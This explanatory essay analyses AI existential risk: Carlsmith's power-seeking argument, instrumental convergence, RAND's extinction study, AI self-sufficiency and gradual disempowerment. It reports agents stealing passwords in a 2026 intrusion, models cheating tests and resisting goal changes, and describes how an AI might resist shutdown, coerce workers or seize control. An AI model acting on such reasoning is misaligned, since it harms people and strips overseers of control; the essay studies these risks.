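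Days earlier Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had resigned from Anthropic and put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at 10 per cent. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball objects that journalists accepted such claims because the people making them build the technology. He argues that the industry has been allowed to set the terms of the debate and has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. On this view, warning that AI is dangerously powerful also advertises its power. Ball quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who complained about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle".

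They are right that building a language model doesn't make someone an expert on extinction, and Coxon's 10 per cent is an opinion. OpenAI's first statement about Hugging Face also fits Ball's description. In it, OpenAI called the intrusion "unprecedented", then invited security teams to apply for access to its models for defence.

The intrusion was real, though, regardless of how the industry framed it. Hugging Face detected and reported it before anyone knew that OpenAI was involved. Hugging Face is also an AI company, and its conclusion that defenders should have a model they can run themselves suits its business of hosting such models. But it had little to gain from announcing that someone had broken into its systems. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its investigation, although it accepted free use of OpenAI's models and let OpenAI remove confidential details from the report.

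The companies have sometimes been slow to publicise these events. OpenAI kept quiet about the German wiki for weeks, according to TechRadar, and Google's case became public about four months after the test. If frightening stories were simply good advertising, both companies would have had a reason to tell them sooner.

Ball's complaint applies better to the word "rogue", which many news reports used. TechRadar's writer admits using it and now thinks it is misleading, because the models were doing what their developers had built them to do. The word also draws attention away from the people involved. OpenAI's staff set tasks that may have been impossible, trained a model not to give up, removed its safeguards and let the run continue after the alert in June. Anthropic and Irregular each thought, without checking, that the models had no internet access.

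## The argument that AI will take over, premise by premise

OpenAI ended the July intrusion by shutting down its own test runs. Nobody could end an AI takeover that way, because AI systems would have gained decisive power over people through their own actions. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith broke the possibility of a takeover into six claims that people can examine one at a time.

### Six premises and their product

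Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, asked how likely an AI takeover was by 2070. He considered systems that outperform the best people at some work that brings power, such as science, hacking or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could do with power over people. He gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

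| Premise | Carlsmith's 2021 estimate |
|---|---|
| 1. Developers can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| 4. Some systems in use do seek power this way, and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
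| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces how good the future can be | 95% |

Multiplying them gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05, or 5 per cent.

These figures are out of date. Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10 per cent in May 2022, and much of the first two premises has since come true. AI systems can break into well-defended companies and raise more money than professional canvassers, and developers compete to sell agents. Setting both premises to 100 per cent and leaving the others unchanged gives a total of 9.9 per cent. But the other figures should probably change too, because Carlsmith thought developers might have fifty years to learn how to make such systems safe.

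### Why power is useful for almost any goal

Carlsmith imagines an AI system that runs the electricity grid for two towns. A flaw in its goals makes it supply only one town during certain storms. People could die, but engineers could correct the flaw. The system would be far more dangerous if it also hacked into other computers to improve its planning, or stopped the engineers from taking back the grid.

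It might do so because systems with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones, a pattern philosophers call instrumental convergence. Money, computing power and continued operation help with nearly any goal. The grid system has reason to resist shutdown even if it doesn't value its own existence, because it can't supply its favoured town once someone switches it off. It also has reason to resist correction, because a corrected system would supply both towns.

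OpenAI trained two teams of AI players to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded them only for hiding or for finding the hiders. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with the blocks. When the seekers began using a ramp to get over the barricade, the hiders learned to take the ramp first and lock it in place. OpenAI had neither rewarded them for controlling ramps nor tried to discourage it.

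One objection is that most people are intelligent but don't try to seize power. Carlsmith replies that they usually have little chance of succeeding. Few people try to build a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. The reply is convincing, though it also suggests that laws and rivals could restrain an AI system as long as it isn't much more capable than everyone around it.

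A harder objection to answer is that developers can train systems not to seek power, which evolution never did with people. A well-trained system might not even consider seeking power. Carlsmith accepts that this is possible but thinks it would be delicate to achieve, because the system would have to plan well, understand that power would help, and consistently ignore that fact.

Current models mostly refrain from seeking power in ordinary work. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) gave seven leading models a total of 2,800 tasks as administrators of a Linux computer. One task was to create an account that let an auditor read the logs and do nothing else. If the model also gave itself unlimited access, they counted this as seeking power. In some runs, they threatened to terminate the model if it passed fewer than 70 per cent of its tests. After correcting for mistakes by the AI judges,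 they estimated the rate of power-seeking at between 0 and about 5 per cent, depending on the model.

The models cheated on tests or resisted changes to their goals more often than they sought power. Azarm and colleagues counted this resistance separately from power-seeking, but instrumental convergence predicts both, so the low rate of power-seeking understates the evidence for the theory. The tasks were also short, and the models could finish them without extra access, though it could help. The agents that collected passwords in July were working on much harder problems, some of which may have been impossible.

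### How training can produce the wrong goal

Developers train modern AI systems by rewarding behaviour that scores well, rather than by writing goals into them, and the score may not measure what the developers want. Carlsmith describes a boat-racing program that received points for hitting green blocks along the course. It learned to drive in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. Another system, trained on human ratings, moved a robot hand so that it only appeared to grasp an object.

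An AI system can score perfectly in training and still learn the wrong goal. Suppose developers train a system to reach the exit of a maze, and a green arrow marks the exit in every training maze. A system that looks for green arrows will score the same as one that looks for exits, and the developers will see the difference only when they move the arrow. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet it produced people who use contraception.

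A more capable system will better understand what its developers want, but it may not adopt their goals. It could behave well in training because good behaviour gets it released. That would require situational awareness, which *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists as a precondition for the wider argument. Mythos 5 lacked this awareness when it mistook real systems for a simulation.

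Preventing a takeover does not require giving AI systems perfect goals. A system only has to behave acceptably in the situations it encounters, and developers can limit its access, test it and retrain it. They can also give it short-term goals, since a system whose goals extend only ten minutes ahead gains little from a long plot. But companies want agents that can work for weeks, so this protection costs them money. Carlsmith put premise 3 at 40 per cent partly because he expected tests to reveal many problems before release, unless systems hid them.

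### From damage to takeover

A trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, but it is still very far from a takeover. Carlsmith expected smaller accidents to come first and make people more careful. But he doubted that every developer would take more care, because a company that spends money on safety can fall behind one that doesn't. Some systems might also behave well for years after their release and seek power only once other disasters had weakened the people who could stop them.

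He gave premise 5 a probability of only 40 per cent because people would fight back. They might shut the systems down, use safer AI systems against them, or contain them in some part of the world. Premise 6 concerns permanent disempowerment, which people could survive. Extinction would also require a physical means of killing everyone, which researchers at RAND have studied separately.

### The claim that any superintelligence would kill everyone

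In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the much stronger claim that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's. In Carlsmith's terms, they would put premises 3 to 5 close to 100 per cent once such a system existed.

Yudkowsky and Soares start from the fact that engineers adjust billions of numbers until a model performs well, without understanding what the numbers do. They therefore expect the model's goals to be hard to predict, just as it would have been hard to predict that humans would like artificial sweeteners from the fact that natural selection favoured people who found enough energy. They argue that very few of the possible goals involve keeping people alive, and that people use land and energy the system could use for something else. They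 also argue that developers get only one try, because every earlier test is on a system too weak to take over, and if the first attempt with a stronger system fails, nobody survives to learn from it. They want AI development halted worldwide.

The philosopher William MacAskill thinks the comparison with evolution is misleading, because developers can choose the training data, examine the results and train again. He also argues that a system with imperfect goals would not necessarily try to take over. If it preferred a small, certain gain to a gamble on total victory, people could make a deal with it.

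In the magazine Asterisk, Clara Collier objected that the argument that there is only one try depends on AI improving in a sudden leap, an assumption the book does little to defend. If AI improves gradually, developers can practise on systems that are almost able to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that there will still be a first system able to take over, and that it may behave differently because it can. This is true, but it makes failure possible rather than nearly certain. How much the practice helps depends on how well developers learn from it, and in 2026 OpenAI restarted its tests after its first warnings.

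### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, reverse the question and ask how humanity could survive. They describe four layers of protection, any one of which would be enough:

- Technical plateau: scientific obstacles prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Ban: humanity forbids the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals do not lead them to destroy humanity.
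- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

They look a few thousand years ahead. They define destruction as extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, or the loss of people's ability to direct their own lives. AI rule that left people free in private would not count as destruction, although it would be permanent disempowerment if it never ended. Their results therefore cannot be compared directly with Carlsmith's.

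Each barrier to an AI takeover has a weakness. AI progress may plateau too late, since millions of AI systems no cleverer than people could be dangerous if they controlled much of the world's economy and weapons. A ban on advanced AI would have to last thousands of years, even though every country would have a reason to break it. An accident could persuade governments to attempt a ban, as the Hindenburg fire helped end airship travel, but governments haven't banned cars, which kill over a million people a year.

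Alignment might fail even if the first powerful systems were harmless. Cappelen and colleagues imagine systems that ignore humanity and leave for space. The companies that built them would try again, because they wanted systems that did useful work. Oversight also has to keep working for a very long time. If the chance of a fatal mistake were only 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one such mistake over a thousand years would be 63 per cent.

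They calculate the chance of destruction by multiplying together each layer's chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed. The answer varies widely across their examples.

| Outlook | Chance that each layer fails (plateau, ban, alignment, oversight) | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 6.25% |
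| Puts most hope in alignment | 90%, 80%, 50%, 60% | 21.6% |
| Puts most hope in a ban | 95%, 70%, 80%, 90% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 90%, 90%, 90%, 90% | 65.6% |

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". They reason that even if a plateau or a ban has an 80 per cent chance of working, alignment or oversight must succeed at least 75 per cent of the time to keep the total risk below 5 per cent. This shows how much optimism a low estimate requires, but it doesn't refute someone with good reasons for that optimism.

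### How the framing changes the answer

Someone who distrusts every specific story about the future might give each one a 30 per cent chance. If a takeover requires six steps, its chance is then 0.3^6, or about 0.07 per cent. But the same distrust applied to stories about survival, where one of four layers has to work, gives a 0.7^4, or 24 per cent, chance of destruction, which is over three hundred times greater.

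Carlsmith knew that adding premises could lower his answer, since people rarely give any premise a probability close to 100 per cent. Someone who gave every premise 50 per cent would get 1.6 per cent from six premises and 12.5 per cent from three. He therefore repeated the calculation with three broader premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. He admitted that this is a weak check, because he was already used to the longer version. When he tried low and high values for his premises, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent.

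Both lists are also incomplete. A takeover could happen without all six of Carlsmith's premises being true, so multiplying their probabilities gives a lower bound if the individual figures are right. Leaving out a way to survive, by contrast, makes the estimated risk too high. Adding a fifth layer with a 50 per cent chance of working would cut the moderate optimist's estimate from 6.25 per cent to 3.1 per cent.

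Correlated failures can matter even more. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that controlling AI is hard, in which case each layer fails 90 per cent of the time, and a 50 per cent chance that it is easy, in which case each fails 10 per cent of the time. Considered alone, every layer still fails half the time. But the chance that all four fail is

0.5 × 0.9^4 + 0.5 × 0.1^4 ≈ 0.33,

which is five times the 6.25 per cent for independent layers. Cappelen and colleagues allow for this by asking how likely each layer is to fail once the earlier ones have. In this example, the failure of the first layer makes it likely that control is hard, so the second then has an 82 per cent chance of failing. Someone who writes down 50 per cent for every layer may have forgotten to make that adjustment.

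Real safeguards could fail together too. A race between countries, for example, would make a ban less likely and leave less time for safety work. But the failure of one safeguard might also help another, if it caused a visible but limited disaster that persuaded governments to agree on a ban.

### Whether AI could speed up its own development

The technical plateau looks less likely if AI can do the research that improves AI. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents completed 46 per cent of their research tasks without help, but their success rate depended heavily on the type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex programming tasks for the software that runs finished models.

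If AI did a share of all research instantly and the rest took as long as before, the speed-up would be

speed-up = 1 / (1 − share done by AI).

A share of 46 per cent would make research 1.9 times as fast, and 90 per cent would make it ten times as fast. OpenAI's real speed-up must be less than 1.9 times if researchers give agents only the tasks that agents are suited to. Even so, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was worried enough about the pace to call for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

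Good's intelligence explosion needs much more than this. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) objects to the growth that supporters of the idea assume. In one model by Nick Bostrom, the intelligence of AI systems doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad thinks such claims need extraordinary evidence, because fast growth often stops. In 1960, for example, researchers extended the trend in world population and calculated that the population would become infinite in 2026, but it is now about eight billion.

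Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, but by the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Chipmakers doubled the capacity of their chips every two years from 1971 to 2014, but by the end each doubling took eighteen times as much research as at the start.

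But research can become harder and still speed up. Suppose that AI does all the research, and that a system twice as capable does it twice as fast. Then

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × (growth in the research needed / 2).

If each doubling also doubles the speed of research, the pace depends on how much more research the next doubling needs. If the first takes a year and each needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, the second takes nine months, the third takes less than seven, and progress keeps accelerating. If each needs three times as much, the second takes eighteen months and progress slows down. The research needed to improve chips rose eighteenfold over about 21 doublings of chip capacity, which is only about 15 per cent more for each doubling. If better chips had made chip research proportionately faster, chip progress would have accelerated.

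That condition is doubtful. Thorstad argues that better hardware has brought less than proportionate gains in intelligence, according to *Summary*, a forum post about his paper. AI researchers must also run experiments, which take time and computing power however good the ideas are. In any case, the doublings would eventually stop, because no process can reach infinity.

*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* concludes that the most extreme intelligence explosions are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could still change what AI can do quickly enough to matter for safety. Two or three rapid doublings in capability might be too many for developers who need months to test a new system. A takeover could also happen without an explosion if people put enough ordinary AI systems in charge of important work.

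### What experts estimate

Expert estimates range from almost zero to near certainty and often refer to different outcomes. In 2022, a Forecasting Research Institute tournament asked AI specialists and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of prediction, about extinction. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The most recent figure in the table comes from Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, in Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* (2026).

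| Source | Year | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.4% |
| AI specialists in the same tournament (median) | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Carlsmith | 2022 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | Over 10% |
| Surveyed AI researchers (median) | 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe permanent disempowerment | 5% |
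| Hubinger | 2026 | AI kills everyone within ten years | Over 10% |

Hubinger's figure is the most alarming, since it covers only extinction and a single decade. But it is one person's judgement, and nobody has a record of predicting such events. The older figures have a different weakness, because the people who gave them had not seen AI agents break into other companies.

The wording of a question can affect the answer as much as the evidence does. Grace and colleagues asked another group in the same survey about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI. Their median estimate was 10 per cent, twice the figure for AI causing such an outcome in any way. The narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one, so at least some of the difference came from the wording or from who happened to answer.

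Most of the spread probably comes from real disagreement. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the reasoning from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. On existential risk, the guests disagreed mainly about what will happen and what causes what, much less about current facts or values. The guests of one podcast are not a fair sample of experts, but the result fits the published arguments.

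Koçak and colleagues compare Yann LeCun, who thinks the danger is overstated, with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks permanent control of a superintelligence is impossible. LeCun expects people's own AI assistants to block harmful systems as spam filters block spam, and points out that countermeasures have followed earlier breakthroughs. Yampolskiy replies that no complex software has ever stayed free of errors indefinitely, and that people could not correct a mistake that caused extinction. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

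Discussion alone seems unlikely to settle this. The Forecasting Research Institute later asked a group of people worried about AI and a group of sceptics to examine one another's arguments for weeks. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was still about 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was about 0.1 per cent.

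## RAND's study of whether AI could kill everyone

Evan Hubinger fears that AI may kill everyone. To do so, it would have to reach people in every mountain valley and on every inhabited island. In May 2025 the RAND researchers Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a report on whether it could. RAND is an American research organisation best known for its work on nuclear strategy during the Cold War.

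The RAND team asked whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. Michael Vermeer describes their method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. They started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and widely spread. They then tried to disprove this by working out how an AI might use nuclear weapons, disease or a hotter climate. One convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis, but failing to find one among these three would not prove it, since an AI might use a method the team never considered.

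### Nuclear war, disease and a hotter climate

The team found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Nine countries have about 12,000 warheads between them. Vermeer writes that even if an AI launched them all, the explosions could not reach everyone and the fallout could not cover all the world's farmland. The fires would also produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. Such a war would be cataclysmic, but some people would probably survive it.

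The RAND researchers were less sure about disease. Vermeer's article calls a pandemic a plausible extinction threat, but the full report is more cautious. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's conclusion that the team could neither determine whether extinction was likely in this scenario nor rule it out. The main obstacle for an AI is that some communities would isolate themselves once they knew what was happening.

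Deliberate warming was the strongest challenge to the hypothesis. Ordinary carbon emissions would not be enough to cause extinction, because people could move towards the poles. But much more powerful greenhouse gases exist, and the report describes their mass production as "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". The team added that it was unclear what AI would contribute.

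Vermeer concludes that it would be very hard, though not impossible, for an AI to cause human extinction. He still opposes halting AI development, because he thinks people should not give up its benefits to avoid a highly uncertain disaster. He would rather cut nuclear stockpiles, restrict the most powerful greenhouse gases, watch for new diseases and invest in AI safety research. Most of those measures would be useful even if AI turned out to be harmless. His case against a halt is weaker, because a pause would only delay most of AI's benefits, whereas extinction would end them. Still, some people would die during a pause while waiting for treatments that AI might have found.

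### Why killing 99.99 per cent of people is not extinction

The number of survivors of any disaster is

survivors = population × (1 − share killed).

With about 8.2 billion people alive, even extremely deadly disasters leave many survivors.

| Share of people killed | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 90% | 820 million |
| 99% | 82 million |
| 99.99% | 820,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,200 |

Vermeer thinks that a few thousand people could eventually rebuild the population, so even the outcome in the last row might not be extinction. If 820,000 survivors increased by 1 per cent a year, there would be eight billion people again in about 930 years.

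A disease can also miss some people. If it killed everyone it infected but never reached one person in a thousand, 8.2 million people would survive. To cause extinction, an AI would therefore have to find the survivors, who would have good reason to hide.

The arithmetic is too optimistic in one respect, because it doesn't account for whether the survivors could stay alive. If deaths were spread evenly, a city of a million people would have 100 survivors, and most villages would have none. The survivors would have to find one another and grow food without fuel or fertiliser. RAND's report acknowledges that such a small population could die out in the next natural disaster.

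Nor does the arithmetic offer any comfort about irreversible collapse, which Vermeer and colleagues deliberately excluded from their question.

### An aim, access and secrecy

The team identified four things an AI would need to kill everyone: an aim to cause extinction, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade people and avoid detection, and the ability to carry on without human maintainers. Vermeer says the attempt would fail if any of the four were missing. He also thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

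An AI that set out to kill people because they could switch it off would lose that reason long before extinction, since 820,000 scattered survivors could not shut down anything important. It would need another reason to hunt them down, such as wanting their land or fearing their descendants.

Gaining control of physical systems is still a large obstacle for an AI. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 stole passwords but did not take over any factories. An AI could gain more control as companies connect it to machines, and RAND has warned elsewhere that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. RAND also says existing security practices could reduce the danger if companies applied them properly. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes exercises about a robot insurgency, in which the participants' priorities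 included making critical infrastructure more resilient and writing a detailed response plan before a crisis.

AI has made more progress on persuasion. It already raises far more money for charity than professional canvassers do. People who would never knowingly help to kill everyone might still do ordinary paid work without knowing its purpose. Secrecy is harder, because the AI would have to hide a very large project from governments and rival AI systems until it was finished. OpenAI overlooked several warnings about its agents in 2026, but Hugging Face noticed the break-in by itself.

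### An AI that is already in control

Critics of the study reply that an AI could take control without killing everyone, and could then take as long as it liked to kill the rest. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one in 8,000 of the Netherlands' nine million or so inhabitants, and the Dutch army surrendered within a day. That figure excludes soldiers killed in the previous days, and the Germans had also threatened to bomb other cities, but conquerors have rarely had to kill more than a small part of a population.

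An AI in that position would no longer need secrecy or speed. It could spend centuries finding the last communities, or prevent people from having children. RAND's calculations about a single sudden attack would then hardly matter.

The reply to these critics is that having unlimited time to kill everyone wouldn't give an AI a reason to do it. The German occupiers could have killed far more Dutch people than they did. An AI that had won might also have little to fear from the people it ruled. Extinction by this route therefore requires an AI to take control and then kill everyone. RAND's study barely addresses how likely either step is. It mainly shows that an AI would find it very hard to kill everyone without taking control first.

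### What computers need from people

An AI that killed everyone today would soon stop working, because people run the power plants that supply its electricity. AI Impacts, a research group, calls such an attack suicide for the AI. An AI that valued its survival would have a strong reason not to try. RAND's argument also applies to an AI that did not care whether it survived, because the power would probably fail before it reached the last communities. Warming is a partial exception, since the greenhouse gases would stay in the air after the machines stopped.

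In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra describes what it would take to remove this dependence. She calls a population of AI systems self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every person suddenly died. The systems would first have to keep the electricity on, which means repairing power plants, cables and cooling equipment. They would also have to replace their chips as these wore out. Robots would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into thin silicon wafers, and etch circuits onto the wafers with some of the most complicated machines ever built. Both the robots and those machines would also need spare parts.

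Early on, an AI might get around some of this by using what people left behind. Suppose it needed 1,000 chips and a fifth of them failed each year. A million salvaged chips would last 5,000 years if they did not deteriorate in storage. Even if most of them deteriorated, the AI would have many years to learn to make more. Solar panels could power a small system.

Robots would probably fail much sooner than chips. A group of robots can keep itself going only if

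robot work needed to repair one robot < work that robot does before it breaks again.

The work of repairing a robot has to include making the spare parts. Suppose a robot works for 168 hours, or one week without a break, before it fails. If repairing it takes 200 hours of robot work, the robots fall further behind each week until they all stop. If it takes 100 hours, each robot has 68 hours left for running power plants and making chips.

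In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee disagree about how soon robots will pass this test. Timothy B. Lee, who writes about AI and robotics, thinks today's robots are much too fragile and expensive to repair, and that their hands are nowhere near as good as a person's. He also doubts that the AI systems would know enough. He thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because much of what the workers know is not written down.

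Cotra expects companies to train AI systems on that kind of knowledge, since automating chip production would be very profitable. A capable enough AI could also do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error. She thinks AI is more likely than not to be self-sufficient within ten years. Lee puts the chance at under 10 per cent within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years. He bases this partly on self-driving cars, which handled 99 per cent of situations correctly years before they were good enough to carry passengers without a driver. His comparison is persuasive about reliability, but less so about how fast companies would build robots once they worked well.

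### How much of the work robots do in 2026

The trade federation IFR (2026) counted a record five million industrial robots in the world's factories in 2025. Most of them repeat a few movements in one place, and people bring them parts and repair them. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra points out that if people stopped working in any major part of the economy, that part's output would fall to zero. Tractors have made farming far more productive, but they would stop working if nobody drove or repaired them.

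Humanoid robots could in principle take over more of this work because they can use tools and buildings designed for people. Sellers (2026), in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*, reports that manufacturers shipped about 25,000 of them in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. About 70 per cent went to laboratories, schools, exhibitions and centres that collect training data, which leaves roughly 7,500 for practical work.

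Those robots do very simple jobs. Humanoids at a BMW factory in South Carolina loaded more than 90,000 metal parts over 11 months, or fewer than 300 a day. Others have moved more than 100,000 plastic boxes at a warehouse in Georgia run by the logistics company GXO. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) describes a larger project, but the rollout will take four years and depends on successful trials.

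Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on the work of tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees, though nobody has made a careful count. If the guess is right, those people outnumber the humanoid robots that went into practical work in the first half of 2026 by more than a thousand to one. None of those robots could yet replace a power plant technician. AI in 2026 is therefore very far from self-sufficient, and RAND's fourth requirement is the one it most clearly fails.

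Robot production could grow quickly if the robots became useful. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, considered a sudden rise to almost unlimited demand at the end of 2027. New factories take six to nine months to build in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries. Manufacturers would also run short of reducers, the precision gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb. Current world output is enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. At those rates, replacing tens of millions of people would take until well into the 2030s, unless robots sped up production by building more robots.

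### How fast an automated industry could grow

Robots that build robots could make industry grow much faster than it ever has. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) assumes that AI can do all the work people do, including operating machinery, and calculates how quickly a fully automated economy could expand. He uses American government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and John von Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow.

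A version with only one product shows how the calculation works:

growth = share of output reinvested × output per dollar of machinery − share of machinery that wears out.

Suppose every $100 of machinery produces $110 of new machinery a year, and $10 of the old machinery wears out. If the owners reinvest everything, they have $200 of machinery after a year, so the economy doubles annually. If they reinvest half and people consume the rest, it grows by 45 per cent a year and doubles in about 22 months. These figures are invented, but Binder's full calculation gives similar doubling times of about a year with full reinvestment and 20 months with half.

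Today's economy cannot grow like this because new factories need new workers, and workers take about twenty years to raise and train. A $30,000 robot that replaced a worker earning $30 an hour would pay for itself after 1,000 hours, or six weeks of continuous work.

Binder expects a slow start, since there are so few robots now. At first, total production would take several years to double, and electricity generation about four. The yearly doubling would come only once the automated part of the economy was large. His estimate is a good answer to anyone who thinks such growth is physically impossible, but it doesn't predict when AI will be able to do all the work. He also thinks robot hardware is already nearly good enough, which Lee disputes.

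Fast growth would not by itself make AI self-sufficient. Binder notes that if people still had to do one task in 20, all workers could move to those tasks, and production could grow twentyfold before workers ran short. But an economy 20 times the size of today's would still stop if those people died. Lee expects people to remain necessary for a long time, because it is often cheaper to automate 99 per cent of a job and pay someone to do the rest than to build a robot that can do it all.

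### Extinction as a side effect

Vermeer writes that none of his team's scenarios "could happen by accident". Critics object that an AI could cause extinction without aiming to, just as people have wiped out other species by clearing forests for farmland. But Sienicki and Sienicki say that an extinction argument must explain why nobody could intervene or adapt.

An automated industry that kept doubling could eventually provide that explanation. Ten doublings would multiply its size by about a thousand. If machines used a thousand times as much energy as the world does today, the waste heat would equal about a sixth of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs. That is roughly ten times the extra heating from a doubling of carbon dioxide, and it would affect even the most isolated villages. Solar power would add less heat, because some of the sunlight it uses would have warmed the ground anyway,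 but it would need enormous areas of land.

RAND argues that people would notice warming severe enough to cause extinction and try to stop it, so whoever caused it would have to hide what they were doing. This is a good argument as long as people can still stop the machines. If they had already lost control, the AI would not need to hide anything. AI could therefore cause extinction as a side effect, without aiming to kill anyone, but only if people had already lost control and industry could run without them.

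Extinction by this route would also require the AI to be almost completely indifferent to people. An industry a thousand times larger than today's could keep a few million people alive in cooled cities using a tiny fraction of its output. An AI that cared about people even slightly might do this. Humanity would then survive but be permanently disempowered, with no say in anything else.

### Ruling people while still needing them

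An AI that needs people to repair its power plants has a good reason to keep them alive, but not to let them make decisions. For thousands of years, kings and slave owners controlled the people whose work they depended on. Cotra thinks that AI systems could plausibly take and keep control of the world while people still did essential physical jobs. Lee can imagine an AI making all the important decisions while people wear cameras and earpieces and do exactly as they are told. He thinks this could become technically possible a decade or more before robots could replace those people, though he hopes people would refuse.

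Refusing to work for the AI would be difficult, even for workers it could not replace. If technicians shut down a power plant to stop an AI, they would also cut off hospitals and water pumps. If the AI had backup power, the outage would hurt the technicians' own families before it affected the AI. A strike also works only if enough people join it. The AI could pay some workers well and threaten others, and if it controlled their messages, it could make organising hard.

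A strike would still have a real chance of stopping the AI while it needed tens of millions of people in many countries, because it could not reliably watch or bribe all of them, and a small group with rare skills could do a lot of damage by walking out. The AI would therefore have good reason to automate those jobs first. Cotra wants researchers to measure how many people the AI industry cannot do without, and to track that number as it falls. If it fell to a few thousand, an AI might find enough willing or frightened helpers, and a strike by everyone else would not stop it.

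## Gradual disempowerment, or losing control without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that companies, governments and cultures mostly serve people largely because they need people's labour. Workers can threaten to strike only while someone needs their work. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has to keep them reasonably healthy and content, even if its leaders care nothing for them. If AI systems did the work, earned the taxable profits, fought the wars and made the films, governments would have less reason to do this. People could then lose their influence gradually, even if no AI system had tried to take it from them.

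The takeover argument depends on AI systems seeking power, but people could also gradually lose control to systems that do what they are asked. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* describes how this might begin. A financial firm's AI traders might beat its rivals' human traders, or a politician's AI adviser might help win an election. The first people to hand decisions to AI would benefit, so their competitors would copy them.

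### Workers, customers and competition

People influence a company by working for it and by buying from it. Employees can refuse an order, leave, or tell a newspaper what they have seen. If AI took over their jobs, they would lose that influence, and if their incomes fell, they would also matter less as customers. More of the economy would then consist of companies selling to one another, including companies that build and run AI.

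Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may get richer while their share of the economy shrinks. If their income doubled while the economy grew a hundredfold, their share would fall to a fiftieth of what it had been. They could buy more of most things, but AI companies could easily outbid them for land and electricity. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer reliably get what they need to live, which in the worst case ends in extinction.

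Competition could push companies in this direction even if their managers saw the danger. Suppose two companies start at the same size. One lets AI make its decisions and grows by 10 per cent a year, while the other has people approve every important decision and grows by 5 per cent. After 20 years the cautious company has 28 per cent of their combined business, and after 50 years it has 9 per cent.

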